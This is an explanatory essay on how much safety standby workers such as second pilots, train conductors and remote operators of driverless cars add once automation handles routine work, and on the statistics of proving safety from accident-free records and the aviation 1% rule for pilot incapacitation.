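# How much safety do people kept for rare emergencies add when AI does the routine work?

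## What is a standby worker, and what does it mean to value one?

A standby worker has little or nothing to do in normal operation and is employed mainly for what they might do in a rare emergency. Automation creates such posts when it takes over the routine part of a job but leaves the emergency part. Someone then has to decide whether the remaining part is worth a salary, which is hard to judge because the emergencies that would show the worker's value almost never happen.

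The second pilot of an airliner is the best-known example. Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, says in the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, a December 2026 statement from an international federation of transport unions, that the two pilots check one another, split the work when something goes wrong, and can each take over if the other falls ill. On a US freight train the equivalent is the conductor, who travels with the locomotive engineer (the driver). The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), the regulator's rule on minimum crews, lists the conductor's emergency duties as setting hand brakes on a stopped train, responding to derailments and chemical leaks, and helping to clear a road crossing for an ambulance. A ship's crew is on hand to deal with fire, flooding or engine failure far from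 port. Driverless cars have remote operators who, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), step in when a car meets an uncertain or dangerous situation.

Pilots, conductors and ships' crews all do routine work too, so none of them is purely a standby worker. Pilots cross-check each other on every flight, conductors reset track switches, and sailors moor and maintain the ship. Remote operators seem closer to pure standby. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and that they do not watch the cars continuously. But they do answer the cars' requests for advice, and we don't know how much of a shift that takes. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven driverless-vehicle companies answered Senator Markey's questions,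 but none disclosed how often its remote staff intervene.

### From five in the cockpit to two

Crews have been shrinking for decades. A long-range airliner such as the Boeing Stratocruiser needed five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Barnhart (2009), in *Going Solo*, traces what replaced each of them. Better electronics replaced the radio operator in the late 1950s and 1960s, radio beacons and then inertial navigation replaced the navigator, and the microprocessor let Boeing build the 757 and 767 for two pilots with no flight engineer. US train crews fell from five people in the 1960s to two, where they have stayed for roughly the last 30 years, according to the Association of American Railroads' *Advancing Technology Continues to Transform Rail Workforce Safety*. Ships lost more people. The National Academies' *Crew Size and Maritime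 Safety* compares a US steamship of the 1960s, with 45 people on board, with a US ship of the late 1980s, with 21, and a Japanese "Pioneer" ship of the same years, with 11. Law and labour contracts also affected crew size. One German design sailed with 14 people under the German flag but needed 21 under the US flag to meet American legal and contract requirements.

Airliners still have two pilots. The aircraft maker Embraer was aiming for single-pilot capability by 2020–25, according to ATI's *The Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), but European rules still require two pilots on large passenger aircraft. AI has reopened the question of whether one is enough. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is moving toward specific requirements for AI in aviation. The ITF wants AI to support two pilots and never to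 replace one. People who favour a single pilot often argue from precedent. Joe Houghton of the Airbus Training Center, quoted by Werfelman (2018), pointed out that nobody thinks twice today about the missing radio operators and navigators. That precedent is weaker than it sounds, because those posts went when equipment took over the daily task that had justified them, whereas the argument about the second pilot is largely about the checking and the emergencies that remain once automation does most of the flying.

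### The formula

For a pure standby worker, the value of the post per hour of operation is:

**value per hour = emergency rate × chance the automation fails to handle the emergency × rescue probability × loss avoided − harm the person adds**

Every term depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had the standby worker not been there.

The emergency rate is how often emergencies arise, and it depends partly on what the analyst chooses to count. If every warning light counts, the rate is high but the automation handles nearly all of them. Counting only events that threaten lives lowers the rate and raises the share that the automation can't handle. As long as neither count misses a dangerous case, multiplying the rate by that share gives the same rate of unhandled emergencies. These are the emergencies that the automation and any remaining crew would not bring to a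 safe end by themselves. A log of interventions would not supply this number, because a driverless car that asks for advice, for example, might have waited safely at the kerb without it.

The value of a standby worker depends on how much the automation can do alone. Some locomotives, for example, have an alerter, a device that sounds alarms if the engineer stops using the controls and brakes the train if nobody responds. The Federal Railroad Administration explains that if a lone engineer collapses on a train without an alerter, the train keeps going, whereas a second crew member could have pulled the brake. An alerter would stop the train anyway, so in that kind of emergency a second crew member adds safety only when the device fails or acts too late.

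Rescue probability is the chance that the standby worker prevents the loss in an unhandled emergency. It is below one because workers make mistakes, such as a conductor setting too few hand brakes, and take time to notice a problem. In a study for EASA, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) cite a simulation in which pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect that a colleague was incapacitated. That delay is usually tolerable in cruise but may be far too long just before landing.

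The loss avoided is how much worse the event would have been without the worker. For example, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Staffing* (2016), an earlier proposal on crew size, credits the crew at an accident in Casselton, North Dakota, with moving rail cars out of danger. The accident still happened, so the loss avoided was only the further damage the crew prevented.

A standby worker can also do harm. People in the rail industry told the Federal Railroad Administration that a second crew member can distract the engineer and is one more person who could be hurt in a crash. The agency thought such cases were very rare but had no data to estimate them. In an opinion piece that names no accident, Barnhart similarly complains that members of the larger cockpit crews of the past spent time and energy managing one another. The worker's wage is a cost separate from these harms,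 to be compared with the value of the post once that value is known.

The formula counts only rescues. A second pilot who spots a wrong altitude setting stops an emergency from starting, so removing that pilot would raise the emergency rate. For jobs that combine prevention and rescue, we should estimate the expected loss of the whole operation with and without the worker, and take the difference.

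Here is an example with invented numbers. An emergency arises once every 10,000 hours. The automation fails to handle 10% of emergencies, and the worker rescues half of those. Each rescue saves $20 million, and the worker does no harm.

1/10,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 × $20,000,000 = **$100 an hour**

That is one rescue in 200,000 hours. A post staffed day and night would have one about every 23 years, so most people who held the job would never make a rescue. The post could still be worth $100 an hour.

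Now suppose better automation fails in only 2% of emergencies. The worker is as skilled as before, but their value falls to **$20 an hour**. The harm from their mistakes doesn't necessarily fall too. If those mistakes caused one $20 million accident in a million hours, they would add $20 an hour of expected loss. That loss would offset a fifth of the worker's value with the older automation and all of it with the newer.

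### Why the factors cannot be measured separately

The $20 figure assumes that the worker still rescues half of the emergencies the automation cannot handle. In 100 emergencies, the older automation fails in ten, and the worker saves five of them. The better automation handles eight of those ten. If the eight include all five that the worker could have saved, the post is worth nothing. If a person can save both of the remaining two, the post is worth $40 an hour. The automation's failure rate is 2% either way, so the value could be anywhere between zero and $40 an hour.

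The factors can be multiplied as long as they all describe the same emergencies. It is a mistake to multiply the automation's failure rate in its own tests by the worker's success rate in simulator sessions full of ordinary emergencies. The rescue probability should be the worker's chance of success in emergencies that the automation has already failed to handle. Likewise, the loss should be estimated for the emergencies that workers resolve, since these may be the ones that would have caused smaller losses.

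A person may well do worse on those emergencies than on ordinary ones, because severe damage, contradictory instruments or several faults at once are hard for anybody to handle. A single cause can also disable both the automation and the human backup, as when a power cut shuts down a machine and its link to a remote operator.

But the dependence can also go in the opposite direction. Rutten and colleagues expect aircraft systems to be able to cross-check a number of predictable tasks but not every situation that matters, which would leave the unpredictable ones to people. ATI urges designers to build automation around both what people do badly, such as staying vigilant for long periods, and what they do well, such as making tactical decisions. If designers managed that, the automation's remaining failures would be in the tasks people do best. Only trials in which people face the particular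 emergencies that the automation failed to handle can show which effect is larger, and the answer could easily differ between a cockpit and a driverless car.

### Putting a price on the loss

Unlike a wrecked vehicle, a death has no market price, so governments use the value of a statistical life, the sum assigned in cost-benefit analysis to preventing one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department adjusts the figure each year for changes in prices and real incomes.

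The number is the total that a large group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death, not the price of any particular person. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) starts from the fact that people already weigh safety against other things when they choose jobs and buy products. Suppose a measure cuts each of a million people's risk of death by one in a million. It prevents one expected death, and nobody can say whose. If each person would pay $14.20 for the reduction, together they would pay $14.2 million.

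On this scale, the $20 million loss in the example equals about 1.4 deaths, and the loss of an airliner with 150 people on board comes to $2.13 billion, not counting the aircraft. If a worker rescues half of the unhandled emergencies, one such airliner emergency every 10 to 11 million hours is enough to make the post worth $100 an hour. A second pilot can therefore be worth paying for even if almost no pilot ever makes a rescue. But the calculation is fragile because it depends on a rate that we can barely measure from accident records.

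### Two tests

Regulators apply two different tests to a standby worker, and the tests can disagree.

One question is whether the post is worth its cost. In 2016, the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that its crew proposal would cost between $7.65 million and $40.86 million over ten years, before discounting. It observed that preventing one death would cover the low estimate and preventing five would cover the high one. The arithmetic holds at the $9.6 million per death that the department used for 2015. Yet the agency also said it had no information suggesting that a second crew member would have avoided any past accident involving a one-person crew. The break-even figure of five deaths is not evidence that the proposal would prevent that many.

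The other test is the equivalent level of safety, which requires a new way of operating to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Wages are not part of this test. The Federal Railroad Administration used this approach in 2024. It lacked the data to put a money value on the benefits of a second crew member, and it required railroads seeking special approval for a one-person crew to show that the operation would be at least as safe as a two-person one.

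EASA requires airlines to show that two proposals would be as safe as flying with two pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot is alone at the controls during cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, the airline plans the whole flight with one pilot. Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalence "can currently not be demonstrated" for the cruise proposal, mainly because of the risk of incapacitation, the loss of cross-checking and the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken. They did not find that the proposal is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given them details of some of the systems meant to make up for the missing pilot, so nobody could estimate how well those systems would work, and under an equivalence test missing evidence counts against the change.

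Suppose the worker who is worth $100 an hour costs $150. The post should be cut if cost is the only criterion, but the equivalence test requires keeping it unless something else prevents as much loss.

The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. In the example, the older automation with a worker leaves an expected loss of $100 an hour, from the emergencies that neither of them saves. The better automation without a worker leaves $40, so an operator who switched to it and dropped the worker at the same time would pass the equivalence test. But if the worker still rescues half of the emergencies the automation fails to save, keeping the worker would cut the loss to $20 an hour, which would be worth doing at any wage below $20 an hour.

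The safety standard for a smaller crew therefore depends on whether better automation arrives before crews shrink. EASA wants proof that new cockpit technology makes normal two-pilot flights safer before it considers smaller crews. A single pilot would then have to match two pilots with the better automation, whose expected loss would be $20 an hour. Removing one of them would double that to $40.

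## What can a record without accidents prove?

In the last example, removing one of two pilots doubled the expected loss from $20 to $40 an hour. An airline could fly with the smaller crew for years without an accident, because the accident rate would still be tiny after doubling. We can use statistics to get a fairly definite answer to how long it would have to fly before anyone could call the change safe.

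The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which assumes that accidents happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per hour and the operation runs for n hours, the expected number of accidents is λn, and the chance of exactly k accidents is

**P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!**

When a record has no accidents, k is zero and the formula reduces to e^(−λn). Butler and Finelli (1993) show where this comes from in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second and has some tiny chance p of failing on each one. The probability that it handles N inputs without a failure is (1 − p)^N, which is almost exactly e^(−pN) when p is small and N is large. The same reasoning applies to flights or miles.

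Real accidents don't quite fit the model. One storm can catch several ships, and crash rates are higher late at night than during the day. These departures can matter. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites results in which a small correlation between failures significantly changed a reliability estimate. But the simple model makes it easier to learn from a clean record, so the limits that remain even under that model are worth knowing first.

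### The rule of three

Suppose an operation has run for n hours without an accident. The rate could still be almost anything, but high rates make the clean record an unlikely piece of luck. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and **λ ≈ 3/n**

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule of three to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can put the risk below about 3%, which is still high if the complication is death. Likewise, an airline that has completed a million single-pilot flights without an accident can put its accident rate below three per million. If the two-pilot rate is one per million, the airline can't yet rule out that flying with one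 pilot has tripled it.

Waymo reports that through June 2026 its driverless cars were in no crashes that caused serious injury or death in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. It compares its record in each city with a benchmark for human drivers on similar roads.

| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound (3/n), per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Chance of a clean record at the human rate |
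|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 | under 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 | 15% |

All three cities show a 100% reduction, but the evidence is much stronger in some than in others. Human drivers would almost never cover the Los Angeles distance without such a crash. They would cover the Atlanta distance without one about one time in seven, so the Atlanta record alone is weak evidence that the cars are better than people. The zero counts may also change, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time.

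The rule gives a ceiling on the risk, but people sometimes misuse it as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that multiplying several such ceilings makes the result even more pessimistic, and that comparing options by their ceilings can give incoherent results. Suppose a new crew arrangement has had 100,000 flights without an accident, while the old one has had ten accidents in 50 million flights. The ceiling is 30 accidents per million flights for the new arrangement and about 0.34 for the old one. The new arrangement looks nearly 90 times worse only because it has far fewer flights on record.

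### Comparing two crew sizes

Testing whether a smaller crew is less safe than a larger one requires accidents to compare. Suppose two groups of airlines fly equally often, one with two pilots per plane and the other with one. If crew size makes no difference, each accident is equally likely to come from either group. If flying alone doubles the accident rate, each accident has a two-in-three chance of coming from the single-pilot group. Deciding between these possibilities from the accident record is like tossing a coin to find out whether it is fair or lands heads two times in three.

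Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference that isn't there (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding one that is (the power). The total number of accidents they need is then

[1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)]² / (2/3 − 1/2)² ≈ **69**

That means about 23 accidents with the larger crew and 46 with the smaller one. If two-pilot flights have one accident per million, each group has to make about 23 million flights. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would take 63 years to make that many. The experiment would also have to let the 23 extra accidents happen in order to detect them.

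The long record of two-pilot flying can reduce the number of flights a trial needs. Waymo illustrates this with a school exam. In a comparison between a class of 20 and a whole district, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the class, so adding more schools to the district hardly helps. If the two-pilot accident rate were known almost exactly, a trial would need only single-pilot flights, about 12 million of them, and would have to distinguish 24 accidents from the 12 expected at the two-pilot rate. But the old flights would need to resemble the new ones in aircraft, routes and weather, or the comparison would measure those differences too. Accident reports would also have to show how many crew members were on board, and missing crew-size data is part of the US dispute over train crews.

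### Targets too strict to test

Software engineers faced the same arithmetic in a more extreme form in the early 1990s. A commonly quoted requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less absurd than it sounds, because 1,000 aircraft with 30-year lives would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and that covers only one of the many systems on board.

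Nobody can test for such high reliability, though. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Fixing bugs along the way doesn't make the testing practical, because the frequent bugs turn up first and the rest take longer and longer to appear. Extrapolating from one experimental program, Butler and Finelli estimated that the last bug the testers had to remove would take about 340,000 years to appear.

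Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the argument to cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so by the rule of three a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release.

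Ten years later, the distance no longer looks impossible. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from the human benchmark. A separate analysis by the insurers' research institute IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. Injuries and ordinary crashes proved measurable, as Kalra and Paddock had expected.

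Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over the distance Waymo has driven, and the 275-million-mile figure applies only to a record with no deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a significant result. It also warns against using national averages as a benchmark, since crash rates vary a lot from place to place. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a fatality rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, with 96 deaths over that distance. That is more than 30 times as far as Waymo has driven.

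Waymo collected most of this evidence by carrying passengers after it had decided to remove the driver. If an airline removed its second pilot in the same way, passengers would bear the risk while the airline collected the evidence.

### Starting from a prior belief

So far the calculations have ignored whatever engineers knew before the first mile. Bayesian estimation includes that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible accident rates, and then updates it with the record. For Poisson events the convenient choice is a gamma distribution with two parameters, a and b. It works as if the analyst had already seen a accidents in b flights, so the prior average is a/b. After x more accidents in t more flights,

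**average rate = (a + x) / (b + t)**

Suppose an analyst expects one accident per million flights, with about as much confidence as seeing one accident in one million flights would justify. The analyst would then set a to 1 and b to 1 million. After two million flights without an accident, the estimate falls to 1/(1 million + 2 million), or 0.33 accidents per million flights.

Other analysts could start from the same best guess but hold it more loosely or more firmly.

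| Strength of the prior | Estimate before, per million flights | Estimate after 2 million clean flights |
|---|---|---|
| Loose (a = 0.1, b = 100,000) | 1 | 0.05 |
| Medium (a = 1, b = 1 million) | 1 | 0.33 |
| Firm (a = 10, b = 10 million) | 1 | 0.83 |

The estimates now differ by a factor of about 17, although all three analysts started with the same average accident rate and saw the same flights. The analyst with the loosest prior gets the lowest estimate. A loose gamma prior averages many very low rates with a few very high ones, and a clean record quickly rules out the high ones. An airline seeking approval could therefore choose a loose prior, describe it as assuming little, and still get a low estimate.

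Littlewood and Strigini also considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, represented by a prior that gives all rates equal weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), so a system has only a 50:50 chance of running without failure for as long again. By this formula, a single-pilot operation with a million accident-free flights would have an even chance of completing the next million without an accident, and one chance in 11 of completing the next ten million.

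They also calculated how strong a prior belief would have to be to make up for a short test. Someone who wants even odds that a system will survive a million hours, but will test it for only a thousand, has to believe in roughly those odds before the test begins, because the test adds almost no evidence.

### Taking the worst prior

Conservative Bayesian inference limits the analyst's freedom to pick a convenient prior. The analyst states only the beliefs they can defend, then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to the problem of showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers.

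Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before any road driving, that the car is 100 times safer than a human. The worst prior puts the other 10% on a car that is only just more dangerous than a human, because that kind of dangerous car takes the most clean miles to rule out. The odds start at 9 to 1 in the car's favour and have to reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, so the clean record must multiply them by about 2.1. That takes **69 million miles**. If the engineers are only 10% confident, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the record must multiply them by 171, which takes **476 million miles**. The 275 million from the rule of three lies in between.

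The shorter distance is sound only if the engineers can justify 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence might come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. It is hard to think of a comparable reason to be 90% sure in advance that one pilot is 100 times safer than the standard that two pilots meet. The method also never supports a claim stronger than the engineers' original target, however far the car drives.

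The worst prior also depends on the question. A prior that is conservative for judging whether the rate lies below some limit may not be conservative for estimating the expected rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using a prior chosen for one question to answer the other leads to unjustified optimism. The 2025 paper by Salako and Muhammad solves the general case for one relevant question, the chance that a system will handle the next m demands without failing. This makes the calculation easier but does not add to the scarce evidence.

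### When one accident dominates the loss

The value formula needs the average loss as well as the rate. A short record can give a badly wrong estimate of the average loss even when it contains many accidents.

Losses are heavy-tailed when a few enormous events make up much of the total. A standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss larger than x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss and α sets how quickly large losses become rare. With α at 1.1, half of all losses are below 1.9 times the minimum, but the average is 11 times the minimum. The largest 1% of accidents cause about two thirds of the damage. A record of 50 accidents has about a 60% chance of including none of these, and an analyst who averaged those 50 would probably estimate the average loss far too low. If α is 1 or less, the model has no finite average.

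The losses from an airliner crash have a fairly clear upper limit, set by the number of people on board and on the ground beneath it. The losses from a derailed train carrying dangerous chemicals vary much more, because the same derailment could happen in a field or in a town. For these trains, it makes more sense to estimate the harm a bad accident could do than to average the harm from past accidents.

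Accident counts also don't show when a worker makes an accident smaller, as the crew at Casselton did. Waymo classifies each crash by its worst injury, partly because the federal reports it uses don't give the number of people hurt. A crash that breaks one leg and a crash that kills five people would each add one to its "serious injury or worse" total.

### Near misses as extra data

Near misses and other precursors (events that could have led to an accident) are much more common than accidents, so counting them seems to make it practical to compare crew sizes. If a certain kind of near miss happens once in 1,000 flights, the comparison takes 23,000 flights per crew size instead of 23 million, and a single airline could finish it in weeks.

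The saving depends on an assumption about how near misses turn into accidents:

**accident rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor becomes an accident**

A change in near misses predicts a proportional change in accidents only if the share of near misses that become accidents stays the same. We can't assume this when the number of standby workers changes, because their job is to lower that share. Suppose engines fail equally often with one pilot or two, but a single pilot loses the aircraft in one failure out of 500 and a pair in one out of 1,000. Switching from two pilots to one would double the rate of accidents from engine failure without changing the near-miss statistics. Near misses are better evidence of how well workers prevent emergencies. If single pilots entered more wrong altitudes, the near-miss count would rise, as long as someone still noticed and reported the errors.

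Developers of driverless cars can track disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the automation, as a possible precursor to accidents. Zhao and colleagues argue that a falling trend in disengagements is useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. A driver may take over less often because the car has improved, or because the driver has come to trust it too much.

Counts of interventions also don't show what would have happened without them. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe how analysts can reconstruct this by simulating what the car would have done, using data logged before the intervention (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*). The result depends on how the simulation models other drivers' reactions. They also found that a log which records failures without separating false alarms from missed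 dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the analyst tries to be cautious. A list of a remote operator's interventions would be this kind of log unless someone judged each case.

### After a software update

A clean record covers only the version of the system that produced it. Engineers update AI systems often, and a new version may fail where the old one did not. Littlewood and Strigini noted that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that apparently the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure.

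Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many software and hardware releases. Waymo pools them because splitting the miles would leave too few in each group for a significant result, and it checks each new release through a separate process before deployment. The pooled record is good evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers, but it is weaker evidence about the newest release. For that release, the record is better seen as evidence that Waymo's approval process has worked so far.

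Discarding the old miles would be wasteful too. How many carry over depends on how confident one is that the new version is no worse than the old. Zhao and colleagues calculated this for a car whose old version had driven 69 million clean miles, enough for the 95% claim under the engineers' strong prior. If the new version is certain to be no worse, all the old miles count and it needs no more. At 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million clean miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch. This is because the old version started with direct evidence for its safety target, while the new one is assumed only to be probably no worse than the old.

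The most recent work also finds that an earlier record replaces only a modest amount of new testing when the surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the first 1,000 winter ones raised confidence in the safety claim from 84% to about 90%, where it levelled off even as more winter driving was added. They leave software changes within this framework to future work.

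Removing a crew member changes the system more than most updates do. To apply the two-pilot record to single-pilot flying, an analyst would have to say how confident they are that one pilot is no worse than two. Supporters and opponents of the change disagree about this, so they would give the same record very different weight.

### Two arguments from silence

The absence of accidents doesn't show whether a worker is needed if that worker was present the whole time. The record would be clean whether the worker had prevented an accident in every emergency or had never faced an emergency. People who want to cut a post sometimes argue that no accident has shown that the person is needed, but they are usually relying on a record of this kind.

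The rule of three shows how much this matters. If unhandled emergencies happen at rate u and the worker's rescue probability is r, accidents happen at rate u × (1 − r). A clean record of n hours puts that product below 3/n, which means that

**u is below 3 / [n × (1 − r)]**

The better a worker is at rescuing unhandled emergencies, the weaker the evidence a record without accidents gives that the worker isn't needed. If the worker rescues half of these emergencies, the ceiling on u is 6/n. If the worker rescues 90%, the ceiling is 30/n, and if the worker rescues all of them, there is no ceiling.

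A record from operations without the worker is much more informative, because r is then zero, but it still has to be long enough. In the earlier example, a second pilot was worth $100 an hour if an unhandled emergency threatened a 150-person airliner once every 10 to 11 million hours. To rule out a rate that high, airlines would need about 32 million accident-free hours with one pilot, or about 64 million with two, assuming that the second pilot rescues half of the threatened flights. The Federal Railroad Administration said it knew of no one-person-crew accident that a second person would have avoided, but how much that shows also depends on how much trains had run with one-person crews.

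Defenders of a post can argue that no accident record has shown that the person can go. This is often true, and it would have been true of the radio operator as well. No finite record can prove that two accident rates are equal. It can only show that the difference is smaller than some margin, which somebody has to choose. If the smaller crew is in fact just as safe, showing that it is less than twice as dangerous takes about 26 accidents in each group, at the same 80% power and a one-sided 5% level. Showing that it is less than 20% more dangerous takes about 370 accidents per group, or 370 million flights at one accident per million. Airlines also can't collect the single-pilot flights until a regulator allows them. If the regulator requires this kind of proof, called an equivalence test, the second pilot therefore stays by default. A regulator may have good reasons for requiring it, but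 that is a decision about who should bear the uncertainty and isn't evidence of how useful the second pilot is.

Both sides tend to overestimate how much a short trial would settle. Suppose an airline runs a trial of 100,000 single-pilot flights, and a regulator starts out thinking it equally likely that the accident rate is one per million flights, as with two pilots, or two per million. The chance of no accidents is 90% at the lower rate and 82% at the higher, so an accident-free trial should raise the regulator's confidence that one pilot is as safe as two only from 50% to 52.5%. A trial with one accident should lower it from 50% to about 36%.

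## Can the value be calculated before any accident has happened?

By the rule of three, an airline would need about three billion accident-free hours to show that a particular kind of fatal accident happens less than once in a billion hours. Aviation doctors nevertheless apply that limit to accidents that follow a pilot's sudden illness. They split the accident into three steps: a pilot collapses, the collapse comes at a critical moment, and the other pilot fails to take over. Each step happens often enough, in flight or in a simulator, to measure. Multiplying the rate of collapses by the probabilities of the other two steps gives an accident rate.

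### The 1% rule

Doctors call this calculation the 1% rule. According to *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of the medical manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), some countries were approaching one fatal accident per 10 million flying hours late in the 20th century and made that their limit for all causes together. They allowed human failure a tenth of the total and medical incapacitation a tenth of that, which leaves one fatal accident per billion hours. They chose these tenths as limits rather than measuring them from accident records, and the same chapter attributes most accidents to human failure of some sort.

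Three estimates connect the budget to a pilot's health:

- A pilot with a 1% chance of incapacitation in a year has a chance of about one in a million in any hour, because a year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000.
- About 10% of flight time is critical, namely the first and last three minutes of a one-hour flight.
- In those minutes, the second pilot fails to take over in at most 1 case in 100.

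1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = **1/1,000,000,000**

The rule assumes that the second pilot always copes during the other 90% of the flight, and that a lone pilot's incapacitation always ends in a fatal accident. A lone pilot in the same health would therefore have one fatal accident per million hours. The second pilot accounts for the whole thousandfold reduction, which means a 99.9% chance of rescuing the flight.

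Regulators use the rule to judge individual pilots. If a heart condition raises a pilot's yearly risk above 1%, the pilot can't fly, even in a two-person crew. European authorities adopted this limit, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not used it when two of its researchers, Greenhaw and Tvaryanas, re-examined it in *Refreshing the “1% Rule”* (2023).

### Where the 1 in 100 came from

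The figure for the second pilot comes from a single simulator study. In 1984 the medical director of a British airline reported more than 1,300 exercises in which the pilot at the controls quietly stopped functioning at a critical point. Nothing else went wrong in 800 of these exercises, and observers judged that two of the 800, or 1 in 400, would have ended in a crash. The crews knew that an incapacitation was coming at some point, so the rule uses a more pessimistic 1 in 100.

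Two crashes in 800 runs are compatible with a true crash rate as high as about 1 in 127, so the rounding allows for chance error in a small sample. We can only guess whether it also allows for the effect of surprise.

In the other 500 exercises a major aircraft system also failed, and eight would have ended in a crash. That rate, 1 in 62, is worse than the rule allows. The ICAO chapter treats this combination as extremely remote, which is reasonable if the two failures are unrelated. But a loss of cabin pressure, for example, can both disable a pilot and create an emergency.

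An older experiment, from 1971, had a much worse result. *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, 2004) reports that 25% of its simulator sessions, which tested subtle incapacitations, ended in a crash. Crews that crashed protested that they "wouldn't let it happen in a real airplane." If 25% were the right figure, the second pilot would reduce the risk 40-fold rather than a thousandfold.

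Training probably explains some of the gap. ICAO began requiring incapacitation training for two-pilot crews in the 1970s, between the two studies. Data on pilots who died on duty fit this explanation. Of 17 such deaths reported from 1961 to 1968, five led to accidents. DeJohn and colleagues found four deaths on US airlines from 1993 to 1998, and none caused an accident. The numbers are small and the aircraft had also changed, but the difference suggests that a second pilot's chance of rescuing the flight depends heavily on practice.

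### What happens on real flights

DeJohn and colleagues searched for every US airline pilot who became incapacitated or impaired in flight during those six years. They found 50 cases in 85.7 million flight hours, or 0.058 per 100,000 hours. In 39 of the cases the pilot could perform no duties at all, which is the situation the 1% rule describes. Evans and Radcliffe (2012), in *The annual incapacitation rate of commercial pilots*, counted every incapacitation they could find among 16,145 British professional pilots in 2004, on or off duty. They found 40, a yearly rate of 0.25%.

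We can put both on the same scale by assuming two pilots on each US flight and spreading the British cases evenly over the year.

| | Incapacitations per million pilot-hours |
|---|---|
| Limit under the 1% rule | 1.14 |
| British pilots, 2004 | 0.28 |
| US airline pilots, 1993–1998 | 0.23 |

The two counts agree well, and both are about a quarter of the limit or less. They are probably too low, since neither study could find unreported cases, and Evans and Radcliffe call theirs a minimum. The average also hides the effect of age, as the yearly rate was 0.23% for men in their 40s but 1.2% for men in their 60s.

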